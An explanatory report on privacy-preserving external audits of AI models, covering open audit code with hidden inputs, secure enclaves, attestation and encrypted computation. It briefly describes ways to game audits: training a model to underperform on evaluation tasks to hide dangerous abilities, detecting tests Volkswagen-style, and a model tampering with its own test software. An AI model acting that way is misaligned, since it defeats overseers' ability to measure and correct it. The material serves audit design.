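# Disclosing audit code while keeping audit inputs secret

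## What the developer sees and what it does not

An audit of an AI system is a test by someone other than the company that built it, such as a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a commercial firm. In one form of audit, the developer reads and approves the program that the auditor will run on its model, but never sees the inputs to that program. The program, called the *audit code*, passes inputs to the model, collects and scores the responses, and releases a result. The *audit inputs* are everything the code runs on, including prompts (the texts the model has to respond to), answer keys, data and parameter values. Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and the non-profit OpenMined tried this split in 2024, with public stand-ins for both the model and the test. Beers and Toner report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) that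 Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, while the biology questions stayed private to the institute.

The split addresses a conflict in ordinary audits between protecting the auditor's prompts and protecting the developer's model. Most outside auditors reach a commercial model through the developer's application programming interface (API), an online channel that carries prompts in and responses back. The API runs on the developer's machines, so the developer receives every prompt in plain text. Developers can promise not to keep the prompts, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that such promises still require trust, since test data can slip into a later training run by accident. Alternatively, the developer can give the auditor the model's *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone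 with the weights and the software to use them can run the model without the developer. Trask, Messing and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

Leakage through APIs appears to have happened on a large scale. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for a total of about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. This required no bad faith, because the researchers had used a means of access whose terms did not rule out training on their conversations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, Google DeepMind, 2026) compares the result of such leakage to a student's perfect score after a glimpse of the exam paper. By that comparison, a developer that has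 read only the audit code knows the exam's format and how it will be marked, but none of the questions.

### What each side wants to keep private

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this conflict the *mutual privacy problem* and define it with sets. Let M be the model's owner and E the evaluator. Each has information it wants to keep from the other (P_M and P_E) and needs information from the other (R_M and R_E). A privacy problem exists when the evaluator needs something the owner keeps private (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty) or the owner needs something the evaluator keeps private (P_E ∩ R_M is not empty). The problem is mutual when both overlaps exist. Information here covers models and datasets, knowledge of what the other party is doing, and assurances, for example that a secret has stayed secret.

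The developer has the longer list of things to keep secret. First are the model's weights, which are expensive to produce and could be misused if stolen. Competitors could also copy the architecture (the number, size and type of the model's layers), the training methods and the procedures for generating responses. Training data is costly to assemble and may contain personal or copyrighted material. The developer may also want to keep unclear exactly which version it has submitted for testing, and it has reason to conceal its safeguards, since details of them would help people get around them.

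An auditor needs several of these items. It has to know which version it tested, or the developer could submit one model and sell another. It may need a version without safeguards to measure the most a model can do. Access to the model's internal workings would make many tests stronger. But even a modest concession can reveal information the developer wants to keep secret. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that an evaluator who receives the probabilities behind a model's responses may be able to work out its size and parts of its architecture.

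On the auditor's side, Bucknall and colleagues name two kinds of secret: the test data, and the methods and metrics.

An auditor may want to hide its test data from the developer for several reasons. Once a developer has the questions, they may end up in the model's training data, and the score no longer measures how the model handles unfamiliar material. The developer could also train on them deliberately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes training a model to underperform on the specific tasks in an evaluation, so that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed, or to behave safely only on those tasks. Some test sets, such as those on cyberattacks, are dangerous in themselves. Beers and Toner add that a private auditor could treat its prompts as intellectual property and build a business on them.

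A separate argument for hiding methods and metrics is that a developer who knows them can game the audit. If the auditor will measure only a classifier's true positive rate, meaning the share of real cases it catches, the developer can raise that rate by making the classifier flag far more cases. This also produces more false alarms, which the audit does not measure. Bucknall and colleagues also draw on the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars used steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise the official test, and those variables closely matched the published procedure. They suggest as a reasonable hypothesis that Volkswagen could not have built so precise a detector without detailed knowledge of the test. Though only a hypothesis, this directly challenges any design that discloses the audit code.

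According to Bucknall and colleagues, the developer needs assurance that the auditor is staying within agreed bounds and handling sensitive material securely. It has no evident need to read the auditor's questions. The obvious way to get this assurance is to watch the auditor at work, but that exposes the questions. Approving the code in advance can solve part of the problem, because the developer can check what the program does with its model without learning the questions.

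### Four ways to divide the secrets

Code and inputs can each be open or hidden, which gives four arrangements.

| Audit code | Audit inputs | Main risk to the auditor | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Disclosed | The developer can train on the exact questions and tune the model to the scoring rule | Small, since it can inspect everything in advance |
| Disclosed | Hidden | The developer can prepare for the kind of test, and the code's output may reveal some inputs | It gives approval without knowing what its model will have to answer |
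| Hidden | Hidden | The result itself may still reveal something | Code that it has not read in full runs alongside its weights |
| Hidden | Disclosed | The questions lose their value once the developer has them | It may not know what the auditor is scoring, or how |

Full disclosure is common in proposals whose main aim is to protect the developer. Bucknall and colleagues found that two schemes for auditing with zero-knowledge proofs (which prove that a computation ran correctly without revealing its secret parts) assume that the model's owner can see the whole audit.

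Ordinary API testing comes closest to disclosing the inputs while hiding the code. The prompts pass through the developer's machines, but the answer key and scoring program can stay on the auditor's, so the developer could see the questions without seeing how the answers are scored. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, therefore has a "semi-private" set for testing through commercial APIs and a fully private set that is never sent to them. Of the two, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private set.

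Some designs hide both the audit code and the data. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, the auditor shares its code and data with a regulator but not with the developer. The code then runs in a sealed-off compartment and outputs a single aggregate result. Because the developer can't read the code itself, it has to rely on the compartment and the regulator's approval.

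An auditor might agree to disclose its code partly because it has limited bargaining power. Most external evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse. Disclosure can also improve the audit. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who, after reading the final report of an outside audit of one of the company's models, realised that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of that help by giving auditors more access and information, which would leave the auditors more independent. That is a fair reply where the developer is willing, but it is less useful to an auditor whose code has to run next to the weights, because the developer's security staff will want to know what the code does, whether or not they have advice to offer.

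A neutral third party could in principle hold both the model and the test and report only the score. Both sides would then have to trust that party with their secrets, and Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up that much control.

### A running example

The arrangement with open code and hidden inputs is easiest to examine in a small case. An auditor has 1,000 secret prompts and a secret key with the correct answer to each. Its code puts every prompt to the model once, marks the response right or wrong, and releases one accuracy figure. The developer reads this:

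```
prompts = [HIDDEN]        # 1,000 texts
key     = [HIDDEN]        # 1,000 correct answers

correct = 0
for i = 1 to 1000:
    response = model(prompts[i])
    if response == key[i]:
        correct = correct + 1

release correct / 1000    # once, to both parties
```

The developer can see all of the code except two lines, which are blank. The visible code shows that the test has 1,000 items, that the model gets one attempt at each with no follow-up, and that a response counts only if it matches the key exactly. Requiring an exact match suggests that the answers are short, perhaps a letter or a number. The developer cannot tell from the code what the subject is, how the items are worded or what the answers are.

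Rajore and colleagues describe the same kind of test mathematically. *M* is the model's architecture, *w* is its weights, *x₁* to *x_t* are the prompts and *l₁* to *l_t* are the correct answers, where *t* is 1,000 here. Item *i* yields a bit *z_i*, which is 1 if *M(w, x_i)* = *l_i* and 0 otherwise. The accuracy is the average of these bits, (*z₁* + … + *z_t*)/*t*. The auditor's secrets are the *x*'s and the *l*'s, and the developer's main secret is *w*.

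The developer's second secret is the *inference code*, the program that combines the weights with a prompt to compute a response. The expression `model(prompts[i])` runs this program without showing its contents. The inference code can be valuable in its own right because it sets out the architecture and the developer's engineering methods. Disclosure in this arrangement is mainly one-way, since the developer reads the audit code but the auditor does not necessarily get to read the inference code.

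The final line of the example is an *output policy*, the rule that sets what the audit releases, to whom and how many times. OpenMined's PySyft software attaches such rules to the code itself. *Syft Code Policies*, part of the PySyft documentation, shows a function with two conditions. One restricts the function to a single named dataset, and the other permits only one run. Such conditions would stop the auditor in the example from repeating the test with a new set of prompts under the old approval.

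### Holding the hidden parts fixed

A developer that cannot see the prompts cannot tell whether the auditor has changed them. A *commitment* makes such changes detectable. Before the audit, the auditor puts the prompt file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string or find a second file that produces the same string. If outsiders might guess the file's contents, the auditor should add a long random value to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, they could hash their guesses and compare the results with the published string. If a dispute arises, the auditor can show the file to a court or a regulator, who can recompute the hash and confirm that the file is the original.

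The developer can commit to its weights in the same way. The hash then lets the auditor identify which model it tested without revealing the weights. Schnabl and colleagues also publish a signed record that binds the hashes of the model, the audit code and the dataset to the result. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests that the owner of a private benchmark could publish its hash together with proofs of particular facts about the data, so that others can learn something about the test without seeing it. A commitment alone shows only that the file has stayed the same, so the hash would be just as valid if the 1,000 questions were badly written from the start.

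These devices fit into a broader framework called *structured transparency*. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for arrangements that enforce chosen rules about who can know what, when, and what they can do with it. The paper divides the task into five parts, using a letter as the example.

*Input privacy* means that someone can process information without being able to read it, as a postal service carries a sealed envelope. In the running example, the loop has to use both the prompts and the weights without showing either to the other side. To do this, the pilots have relied on a secure enclave, a processor mode that encrypts memory so that the machine's operator cannot read the computation.

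*Output privacy* concerns what a recipient can work out from the result. A letter writer protects it by leaving sensitive details out of the letter. In the audit, it depends on whether the developer can work out the prompts from the accuracy figure.

*Input verification*, the signature on the letter, gives assurance about where the inputs came from and what properties they have. The two commitments provide some of that assurance. *Output verification*, the wax seal, here gives evidence that the published figure came from the approved loop. *Flow governance* determines who can change the arrangement. The authors liken it to shipping the letter in a safe that only the recipient can open. In the example, neither party should be able to alter the code, run it again or redirect the result without the other's consent.

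Trask, Bluemke and colleagues warn that privacy and verification conflict, and the open-code design is a compromise between them. Hiding the prompts provides input privacy. Disclosing the code helps with output verification and flow governance, since the developer can hold a computation to agreed code only if it has read that code. Neither step secures output privacy, because the enclave would still run the example if its last line released the list of prompts instead of the score.

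The value of the arrangement therefore depends on how much *gaming* the secrecy prevents and on whether the approved code, which processes all the hidden prompts, can leak them. Gaming means raising an audit result without improving the property that the audit is meant to measure. A developer that has never seen the 1,000 prompts cannot train its model on their answers (*item-level gaming*), but it may still be able to exploit what it knows about the kind of test (*class-level gaming*).

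## How a developer approves code that runs on hidden inputs

A developer's approval of the audit code means little unless the machine runs that code and no other. The auditor also worries that the machine's operator will see the prompts, since whoever operates a computer can normally read everything on it. If the two sides rent a machine from a cloud company, an employee of that company could copy the weights and prompts from memory, or run a different program and send back an invented score. A secure enclave protects against both the copying and the switch to another program.

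### Keys and encrypted memory

An enclave runs on a processor that the manufacturer has modified to support enclaves. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. During production, the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a *private key* and a matching *public key*. Only the chip can sign a message with the private key, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. The manufacturer publishes certificates confirming each chip's public key, so an outsider can tell a genuine chip from software that imitates one.

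The chip encrypts everything an enclave holds in memory with a separate key, which it creates each time the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory or the hard disk.

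Large language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the GPU needs similar protection. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to offer it, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (2024), their report on the trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute.

This protection still requires trust, because the cloud company and the chip manufacturer could defeat it if they worked together. It would also fail if a chip's secret numbers leaked, or if the manufacturer mishandled the keys it uses to issue certificates. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as close to one that needs no trust, and say it depends on the two companies having too little incentive to collude.

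### How attestation identifies the software

Encryption also prevents the developer and the auditor from seeing which program is running inside the enclave, so they rely on *attestation*, a signed report from the hardware that identifies the software the enclave has loaded.

They need to know this because an enclave protects bad software as well as it protects good software. Trask, Messing and colleagues give two examples. If the software allows remote login, an administrator could log in and change the code after the chip has signed its report. If it includes a program that one party has never inspected, that program could copy the party's data out of the enclave. Enclaves therefore run stripped-down software. The operating system does not support a keyboard, mouse, screen or remote login, and the applications have few or no ways to send messages out.

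Every piece of software that could break the protection belongs to the *trusted computing base*. It includes the firmware that starts the machine, the core of the operating system, the tools that launch other programs, and the application itself. A single flaw in any of them can expose the secrets.

The attestation report covers the software layers through a chain of hashes. Each layer hashes the next one before handing control to it as the machine starts, which is called *measurement*. A change to any layer produces a different hash. The chip signs the full set of hashes, and the enclave adds a public key that it has just created. The auditor uses that key to set up an encrypted connection, which ensures that its prompts go to the software described in the report and not to another machine that can also produce a valid report.

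A hash alone shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does. *Reproducible builds* link the hash to source code that the developer can read. The publisher releases the source and sets up the build process so that anyone who builds from it gets exactly the same file, down to the last bit. The developer can then read the source, build the file, hash it and compare the hash with the one in the report, or leave the rebuilding to someone it trusts. Since all honest rebuilders get the same hash, a single one who publishes a different value is enough to expose a substitution.

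Before sending any data, each party checks the report itself, so neither has to rely on the other's result. It traces the signature back to the manufacturer's certificate. It looks for the *nonce*, a random number it has just supplied, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. It then compares every hash with the value it expects and releases its weights or prompts only if they all match.

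The lowest layers are an exception, because Intel and AMD do not publish the source code of the software built into their processors, so outsiders cannot rebuild it. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that relying on this software requires little extra trust, since the same manufacturer already vouches for the signature on the report. The built-in software is also the same for every customer, so a machine's operator cannot alter it for one victim. A party can also refuse to deal with a chip that runs an outdated version.

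The 2026 pilots did not meet the full standard. They used Google's Confidential Space, whose operating system has open source code and published hashes. But the build process takes private signing keys as input, so outsiders can't reproduce individual versions. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation reports, although Google was the company under audit.

Measurement is also limited because it records the software only as it loads. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that if an advanced model tampered with its own test software, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. That would require the enclave to keep measuring its software during the run, because a hash taken at startup would miss the tampering, just as it would miss the administrator who logs in later.

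### The two millionaires

Cloud companies offer enclaves mainly to protect one customer from the cloud company. An audit has two customers who need to keep secrets from each other. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a summary of the pilots, stresses that encrypted hardware alone does not protect them from each other. The millionaires' problem, an old puzzle in cryptography, shows what else the two sides need.

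Two millionaires want to know which is richer, but neither will disclose a bank balance. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program. The program takes a number from each person, outputs the name of whoever entered the larger one, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check that the attestation report matches it, and send in their balances. If the balances are $4 million and $7 million, the millionaire with $4 million learns only that the other has more.

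Each party could approve the program without seeing the other's balance because the program handles every pair of balances the same way. The enclave alone would not protect them, since a program that printed both balances would also pass attestation.

In an audit, the weights and the prompts take the place of the millionaires' balances. The developer reads the loop in the running example, sees that it releases one accuracy figure, and can approve it for any 1,000 prompts. The millionaires could read the whole program, but an audit also runs the developer's inference code, and sometimes scoring methods that the auditor wants to protect, so each side may have code it is unwilling to show. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting either side hide parts of its code if software can confirm that those parts call only functions on an agreed list.

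### From mock assets to shutdown

OpenMined's PySyft software organises the exchange between the two sides. One party rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege over it. Each side then requests an attestation report and makes the checks described above.

The person who writes the audit code can't test it on the real prompts or the real model, so each side supplies a *mock asset*, an invented stand-in with the same format as the secret one. In the running example, the auditor's mock file could hold three made-up questions, such as "Which of these is a mammal: (A) trout, (B) bat?", with the answer key B, A, A. The developer's mock model could be a single line of code that returns "B" to every prompt. If the loop gives the correct accuracy of one third on these mock assets, it will probably run on the real ones too. Where the model has a standard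 interface, as most chatbots do, the developer can name the interface instead of supplying a mock model.

In the 2024 trial, a researcher at either organisation could write the code in Python and import any outside package. This is convenient for the author but makes review harder, because each package adds code that will run next to the weights.

The author submits the code with input, output and runtime policies. In the running example, an input policy would name the prompt file, answer key and model that the code may use, and a runtime policy would set the conditions under which the enclave may execute it. The example's last line already contains the output policy.

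Staff on each side then independently review the code, policies and settings. A careful reviewer at the developer would check that only the last line sends anything out, that it sends a single number, and that the code uses the weights only to generate responses. The reviewer can check all of this without seeing the prompts or learning what the model will be asked. Both sides sign once they are satisfied, and each can use a shared log to check every action recorded in the project.

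The published workflows differ on when the secrets enter the enclave. In 2024, both sides signed first and then sent the model and the dataset from their own servers over encrypted channels. This order could let the auditor change its prompts after the developer has signed, unless the auditor has already published a commitment to the prompt file. In the 2026 procedure from Trask, Messing and colleagues, each side uploads its code and secret files together, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. The secrets are then in the enclave while people are still reading the code, so both sides depend on PySyft to block anything unapproved.

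The enclave runs the code without anyone having to make further decisions, then sends the result to the party or parties named in the policy. In 2024, only the researcher who had started the run received the result. The enclave then shut down and deleted any remaining data, following instructions in the software that both sides had checked.

Someone who took no part in the audit may want proof of what produced the result. Sun and Choi's *ManaTEE* describes an open-source system, begun at TikTok in 2024, that provides this proof. Two parties agree on a test script, the enclave runs it on a secret model, and the signed result includes hashes of the model and the script along with a nonce. An audit with hidden prompts would also need a hash of the prompt file, which Schnabl and colleagues include in their record. Sun and Choi claim that even a malicious script could not send the model out of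 the enclave. The script can read the weights inside the enclave, so encryption alone can't ensure this, and the system has to block every route the script could use to send them out.

### The 2024 trial

OpenMined had used the same basic procedure in a simpler case, where all the secret data belonged to the company that approved the code and the researchers had nothing to hide from it. In 2023 it worked with the video platform Dailymotion and the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and online companies formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. As Beers and Toner recount, outside researchers used mock data to write code that tested whether Dailymotion's recommendations favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the code and ran it on the real data, and the researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive content.

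The trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute added a dataset that the outside party, at least in principle, wanted to keep secret. In fact, both the model and the dataset were public. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, for the institute's confidential tests. Each organisation set up its own server, and the enclave ran on a third machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. Connecting the three required changes to firewall rules, which both sides explicitly approved.

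Writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Beers and Toner report, less precisely, that the evaluation took under two hours once the assets were in place.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues present the trial as a test of procedure, and it is good evidence on that point. Staff at a government body and an AI company agreed on a computation, signed it and received a result without either side seeing the other's file. The trial is much weaker evidence on security, because nobody stood to lose anything if the protection failed and the report describes no attempt to break it. The researcher could also see GPT-2's entire architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real audit.

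The timing is probably a best case, because a reviewer has little to worry about with five questions and a public model, and everyone whose approval was needed was already on the call. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues intended to measure the bureaucratic burden by how long each organisation took to gather its approvals, but they report no figure for the weeks or months before the call.

### The 2026 pilots

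On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two audits in which both the model and the prompts were actually secret. Isaac and colleagues call this the "world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier class AI model". "Double-blind" here means the developer cannot see the prompts and the auditor cannot see the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues also call the pilot a world first in their technical report. The claim's qualifiers matter because they also mention earlier work that tested encrypted medical imaging models inside Google's Confidential Space.

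"Frontier class" is a generous description of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which MINT Lab notes was introduced on Google's developer blog as the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family. It ran on Google's cloud, using a single 80 GB H100 GPU and an Intel processor with encrypted memory. The largest models need many GPUs. Trask, Messing and colleagues name linked clusters of enclaves as the next step, which neither the 2024 trial nor the 2026 pilots tried.

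AVERI, a US non-profit, ran the first audit. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that he co-founded it to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. The audit's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons that tests whether chatbots respond safely to dangerous or harmful requests. When AILuminate launched in December 2024, it had 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 confidential ones for official tests, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). This pilot audit used a separate reserve set that no model had ever processed, with prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. This was sensible because no earlier test through a developer's API could have exposed these prompts.

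AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its own staff judge them. MLCommons normally grades AILuminate responses automatically, and acknowledges that this adds noise where the criteria are subjective. In the pilot, the responses left the enclave for human grading, whereas in the running example the enclave does the grading and releases one number. The responses had to go to AVERI alone, because a response to a dangerous request often reveals the request. Attestation could help show where the responses came from, but not whether AVERI had judged them correctly, because the judging took place outside the enclave.

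Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second audit on the same model, using its own private prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the prompts or responses in either audit. OpenMined also refers readers to separate accounts by AVERI and MLCommons.

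The joint technical report and the announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenMined don't give the scores for either audit, the number of prompts used, or the length of the runs, and they describe no attempt by outside experts to break the protection. The technical report also doesn't include the audit code that Google approved, so readers can't judge how much that code disclosed about the tests. Google could not run Gemini with open-source components alone, so some of the inference code remained closed to inspection. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

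Trask, Messing and colleagues judge the method by whether organisations trust it enough to put valuable assets into it. The pilots passed that test, which the 2024 trial could not, because Google put in proprietary weights and MLCommons put in prompts that would lose much of their value if they leaked. But Google risked only a small, inexpensive model on its own cloud, and a company might hesitate longer to put its most capable model on someone else's machines.

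### The cost of review

Trask, Messing and colleagues conclude that code review and legal agreement have replaced computing overhead as the main obstacle to such audits. The enclave slows the computation by less than 5%, a figure they take from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure themselves. In the 2024 trial, agreeing on what to run took about 27 of the 28 minutes.

One timed call on a toy problem is weak evidence for a general claim, and the 2026 report adds no timings, but there are other good reasons to believe the claim. The hardware adds a few per cent of overhead whether the audit is simple or complicated, while review becomes harder with every extra line of code and every imported package. The developer's security staff have to be satisfied that the code cannot leak the weights, and the auditor's staff that it cannot leak the prompts. OpenMined lists further problems that privacy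 technology researchers have largely overlooked, such as how to connect two organisations without opening new holes in their firewalls, and what to do when they update their software at different times.

The legal work is harder to assess. Beers and Toner say the Dailymotion project avoided extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the company's data, but legal agreement is again a bottleneck in the 2026 report. Higher stakes could explain the difference, since leaked weights or weapons prompts could do far more harm than a leaked table of video recommendations.

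Participants in the 2024 trial complained about the amount of technical detail and asked for something like the padlock that web browsers display for a secure connection. Trask, Messing and colleagues adopt this as a long-term goal. Software can check signatures, nonces and hashes the same way every time, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. But to decide whether a new piece of audit code is acceptable, someone has to work out what it could do with a secret model. Reusing code would reduce this work. If ten auditors ran the loop from the running example on ten different sets of prompts, the developer would need to study the loop closely only once.

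In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a research agreement between its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and OpenMined. The two will use PySyft and later software to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards and recommended practices. The announcement does not name a model or developer, or give a date for a trial.

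NIST has also started a separate testing programme that hides the test data in a more traditional way. Researchers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data in a closed environment, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The first three tasks involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. A closed environment controlled by a public body could spare the two sides much of the negotiation over code, but only if developers trust that body with their models.

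## Encrypted computation and proofs in place of secure hardware

Anyone who uses an enclave has to trust the chip manufacturer and the cloud company. Three cryptographic methods avoid the need for special hardware. With *homomorphic encryption*, the developer runs its model on encrypted prompts. With *secure multi-party computation* (MPC), the two sides run the model jointly, and neither holds a readable copy of the other's data. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the developer runs the model alone and proves that the result came from a particular set of weights, without revealing them.

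All of these methods need the program expressed as a *circuit*, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. The developer has to run at least part of the circuit, so it learns that part of the audit code whether or not the auditor wants to disclose it.

### Computing on encrypted prompts

In the running example, the auditor would encrypt its 1,000 prompts with a key that only it holds and send them to the developer. With homomorphic encryption, adding two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum, and multiplying them gives the encryption of their product. A language model's computation consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so the developer can run its model on the encrypted prompts and return encrypted responses, which the auditor decrypts and marks.

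The developer sees neither the prompts nor the responses. This secrecy rests on mathematics and, as *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out, does not require trust in any hardware or software. The developer still learns the length of each input and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model generates. The auditor could hide differences in input length by padding all its prompts to the same size.

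The weights stay on the developer's machines, with one exception. In Fan, Chen and colleagues' *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), the user's computer converts each token into a list of numbers before encrypting it, so the user needs the model's conversion table, which is part of the weights. This is harmless in their setting because they treat the whole model as public, but an audit of a secret model would need another solution.

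The developer's machine cannot read the encrypted values, so it cannot branch on whether an answer is right. To return only the accuracy figure, the program must replace the line `if response == key[i]` with arithmetic. If every answer is one of four letters, B can be written as (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying the response and the correct answer position by position, then adding the products, gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The sum over all items is the number correct. The machine performs the same operations for every prompt, so its running time cannot reveal which answers were right. But only the auditor can decrypt the total, so the developer has to trust the auditor to report it correctly.

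CKKS, the encryption scheme in both systems, supports only addition, multiplication and a way of shifting numbers along a list. Language models also need division, exponentials and square roots. Engineers replace these with polynomials that approximate them over a limited range, so the audit tests an approximation of the model. Fan and colleagues measured the effect on Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, by running the polynomials without encryption. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 12.67 to 12.79. The increase was small, but they used only eight short passages and did not report perplexity for the encrypted model.

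The limited range is a bigger concern for audits. Fan and colleagues based the ranges on ordinary text and added safety margins, but acknowledge that some inputs could still fall outside them. Prompts written to provoke unusual behaviour seem more likely to fall outside. Smaller networks may pose fewer problems. In *Applying Deep Neural Networks over Homomorphic Encrypted Medical Data*, Vizitiu, Niƫă and colleagues (2020) tested a different scheme, intended for patient records, on a network that recognises handwritten digits and found no loss of performance.

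Encryption alone gives the auditor no assurance about which model ran. Fan and colleagues and Jayashankar and colleagues both assume that the server follows the procedure, though it may try to read the data. A developer facing a safety audit has a reason to break the procedure, for example by substituting a more cautious model, and the encrypted responses would look just as valid. *Verifiable* homomorphic encryption adds a proof that the server performed the right computation. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026) aims to make such proofs more efficient, but they are still far from practical. An earlier approach it discusses has application-level estimates only for a small example built around a single encrypted multiplication.

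### Computing on secret shares

In MPC, each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking *shares*. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 100, and part of the auditor's prompt is the number 42. The auditor picks 67 at random, sends it to the developer and keeps 75, because 67 + 75 = 142, which wraps around to 42. The developer learns nothing from the 67. The developer splits one of its weights, 5, in the same way, by sending 31 to the auditor and keeping 74.

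To add the prompt and the weight, each side adds the shares it holds. The auditor gets 75 + 31 = 106, or 6, and the developer gets 67 + 74 = 141, or 41. Together these make 47, the correct sum. Multiplication is harder because it combines shares held by different sides, so the two sides have to exchange messages. A language model needs a huge number of multiplications, so communication is a large part of the overhead. At the end of the running example, the two sides would combine only their shares of the accuracy figure.

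Neither side sees the other's secrets, but an auditor also needs to know that the developer entered the right model. A hash calculated inside the joint computation can provide this assurance, and fairness researchers have designed such an audit. *Blind Justice* (2018) proposed that a company and a regulator could certify a model as fair without either of them reading users' sensitive data. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to a regulator's secret test set.

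In this design, each test case has a correct label and belongs to a group, such as an ethnic group. The regulator enters the cases into the joint computation and the company enters its model. The circuit runs the model on every case, calculates the error rate for each group and finds the largest difference between any two groups, called the *fairness gap*. It outputs a single bit for pass or fail and a hash of the model. If the model passes, the regulator signs the hash. When a customer later uses the model, a second joint computation calculates the hash again, which prevents the company from certifying one model and serving another. The protocol remains secure if the company breaks the rules, but not necessarily if the regulator does.

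An unfair model could pass a short test by luck, so Segal and colleagues derive a minimum number of cases for each group:

2 / (ε − g)² × ln(2GY / δ)

Here ε is the largest fairness gap that the regulator accepts, g is the gap measured in the test, G is the number of groups, Y is the number of possible labels and δ is the probability of error that the regulator accepts. For 100 groups, a measured gap of 0.05, a limit of 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the paper's worked example gives about 6,800 cases per group. It uses a slightly different expression from the formula above, which gives about 6,100 with two labels. Either way, the regulator would need more than 600,000 secret cases.

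Segal and colleagues tried the statistical test on six datasets. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a normally trained model passed at a limit of 0.05, with 97.6% accuracy and a gap of 0.007. A second model, trained on fewer examples from the smallest group, was almost as accurate at 97.0%, but its gap of 0.034 was too close to the limit to certify with the number of photographs available. No model passed on three of the datasets, even at a limit of 0.1, because the test sets were too small or the gaps too large.

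A regulator without secret data could use a variant in which the only hidden input is a set of random numbers. The company knows the test images and the program that will rotate, crop and blur them with noise, but it must finalize its model before the regulator draws the random numbers. Segal and colleagues tried to beat this test with a model that behaved fairly on images resembling the test set and unfairly on others. Reducing its fairness gap to that of a fair model lowered its accuracy from 91.4% to 81.9%. This is encouraging, but the guarantee depends on the assumption that unfair models will also show a gap on altered images, which Segal and colleagues support with experiments but do not prove.

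Segal and colleagues did not implement the cryptographic part of the design. They estimate from a count of logic operations that hashing the model adds about 25% to the computation needed to run it under MPC.

### Proving which model ran

Unlike homomorphic encryption, a zero-knowledge proof assures the auditor that the stated responses came from the weights the developer committed to. The developer commits to its weights, runs the model and produces a short proof, which the auditor can check without repeating the computation.

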